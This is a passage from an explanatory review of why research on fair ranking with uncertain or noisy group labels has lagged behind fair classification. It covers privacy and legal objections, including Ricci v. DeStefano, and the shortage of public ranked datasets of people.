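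A re-ranker needs group information about the people it is ranking. Zhang and colleagues consider this a drawback, partly for privacy reasons. Cai adds a legal objection that adjusting a list after scoring can amount to using different selection criteria for different groups. Cai cites *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), in which the US Supreme Court ruled against a city that had discarded the results of a promotion exam because of the racial mix of those who passed.

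These authors use the argument to defend their own methods, not to explain the lack of research on noisy labels. As an explanation, it has a weakness, because missing labels create a need for methods that work without them. For example, US law bars lenders from asking most applicants about race, which encouraged research on estimating it. Olulana and colleagues also cite surveys in which developers describe how hard it is to promote fairness without such data.

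Zhang and colleagues incorrectly list Mehrotra and Vishnoi's program among the methods that rely on group labels when ranking. The program takes probabilities instead, but a probability for each applicant raises many of the same privacy concerns.

Privacy and the law don't seem to be the main obstacle. They may explain why few people work on re-ranking with guessed groups, but not why so few have tried noise-tolerant training for learning to rank, where a model can use labels only in training and the corrections from classification fit best. *Fairness for Robust Learning to Rank*, published in 2021, makes training robust to outliers, but as Mehrotra and Vishnoi point out, it still needs accurate group labels. Zhang and colleagues' own method also treats the training labels as correct.

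### Too little public data

Testing a ranking method for uncertain groups requires a realistic ranking of people and each person's guessed and true group. Ghosh and colleagues needed the true groups to produce both the unfair list they started from and the list an ideal re-ranker would give. But for race, they had only crowd workers' judgments.

Mehrotra and Vishnoi reused data, or code for generating it, from earlier papers in all three of their main tests. Classification researchers have far more datasets to choose from. Wang and colleagues list 22 datasets of separate records and nine network datasets, none of which consists of ranked lists.

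Researchers can get around this by sorting a classification dataset by some score. Kliachkin and colleagues ranked people in German Credit by loan size, and Olulana and colleagues ranked law students. But this produces only one list from one pool, so it can't show whether label errors cancel out or build up over many searches. The Wikipedia data that Jaenich and colleagues used do include many searches, but they rank articles rather than people, who may withhold or misreport their group.

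Fair classification research is also short of realistic data. Wang and colleagues complain that researchers often simulate missing labels by deleting them from complete datasets, which may not reflect how people withhold information. Classification researchers have still published many methods, so the data shortage can't fully explain why ranking has received less attention.

Ranking may also have received less attention because the companies that run large ranking systems keep the best data to themselves. None of these authors suggests this, but it fits the research on LinkedIn's recruiter search. Geyik and colleagues could run a live experiment on recruiters because they worked at LinkedIn, while Behzad and colleagues, working from outside, had to collect rankings one search at a time and guess candidates' gender.

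Banks also keep their loan files private, but this did not hold back fair classification because researchers could predict income from public census records instead. Ranking has no equally convenient substitute, since a census can supply names, incomes and self-reported race but not which applicants a recruiter saw first.
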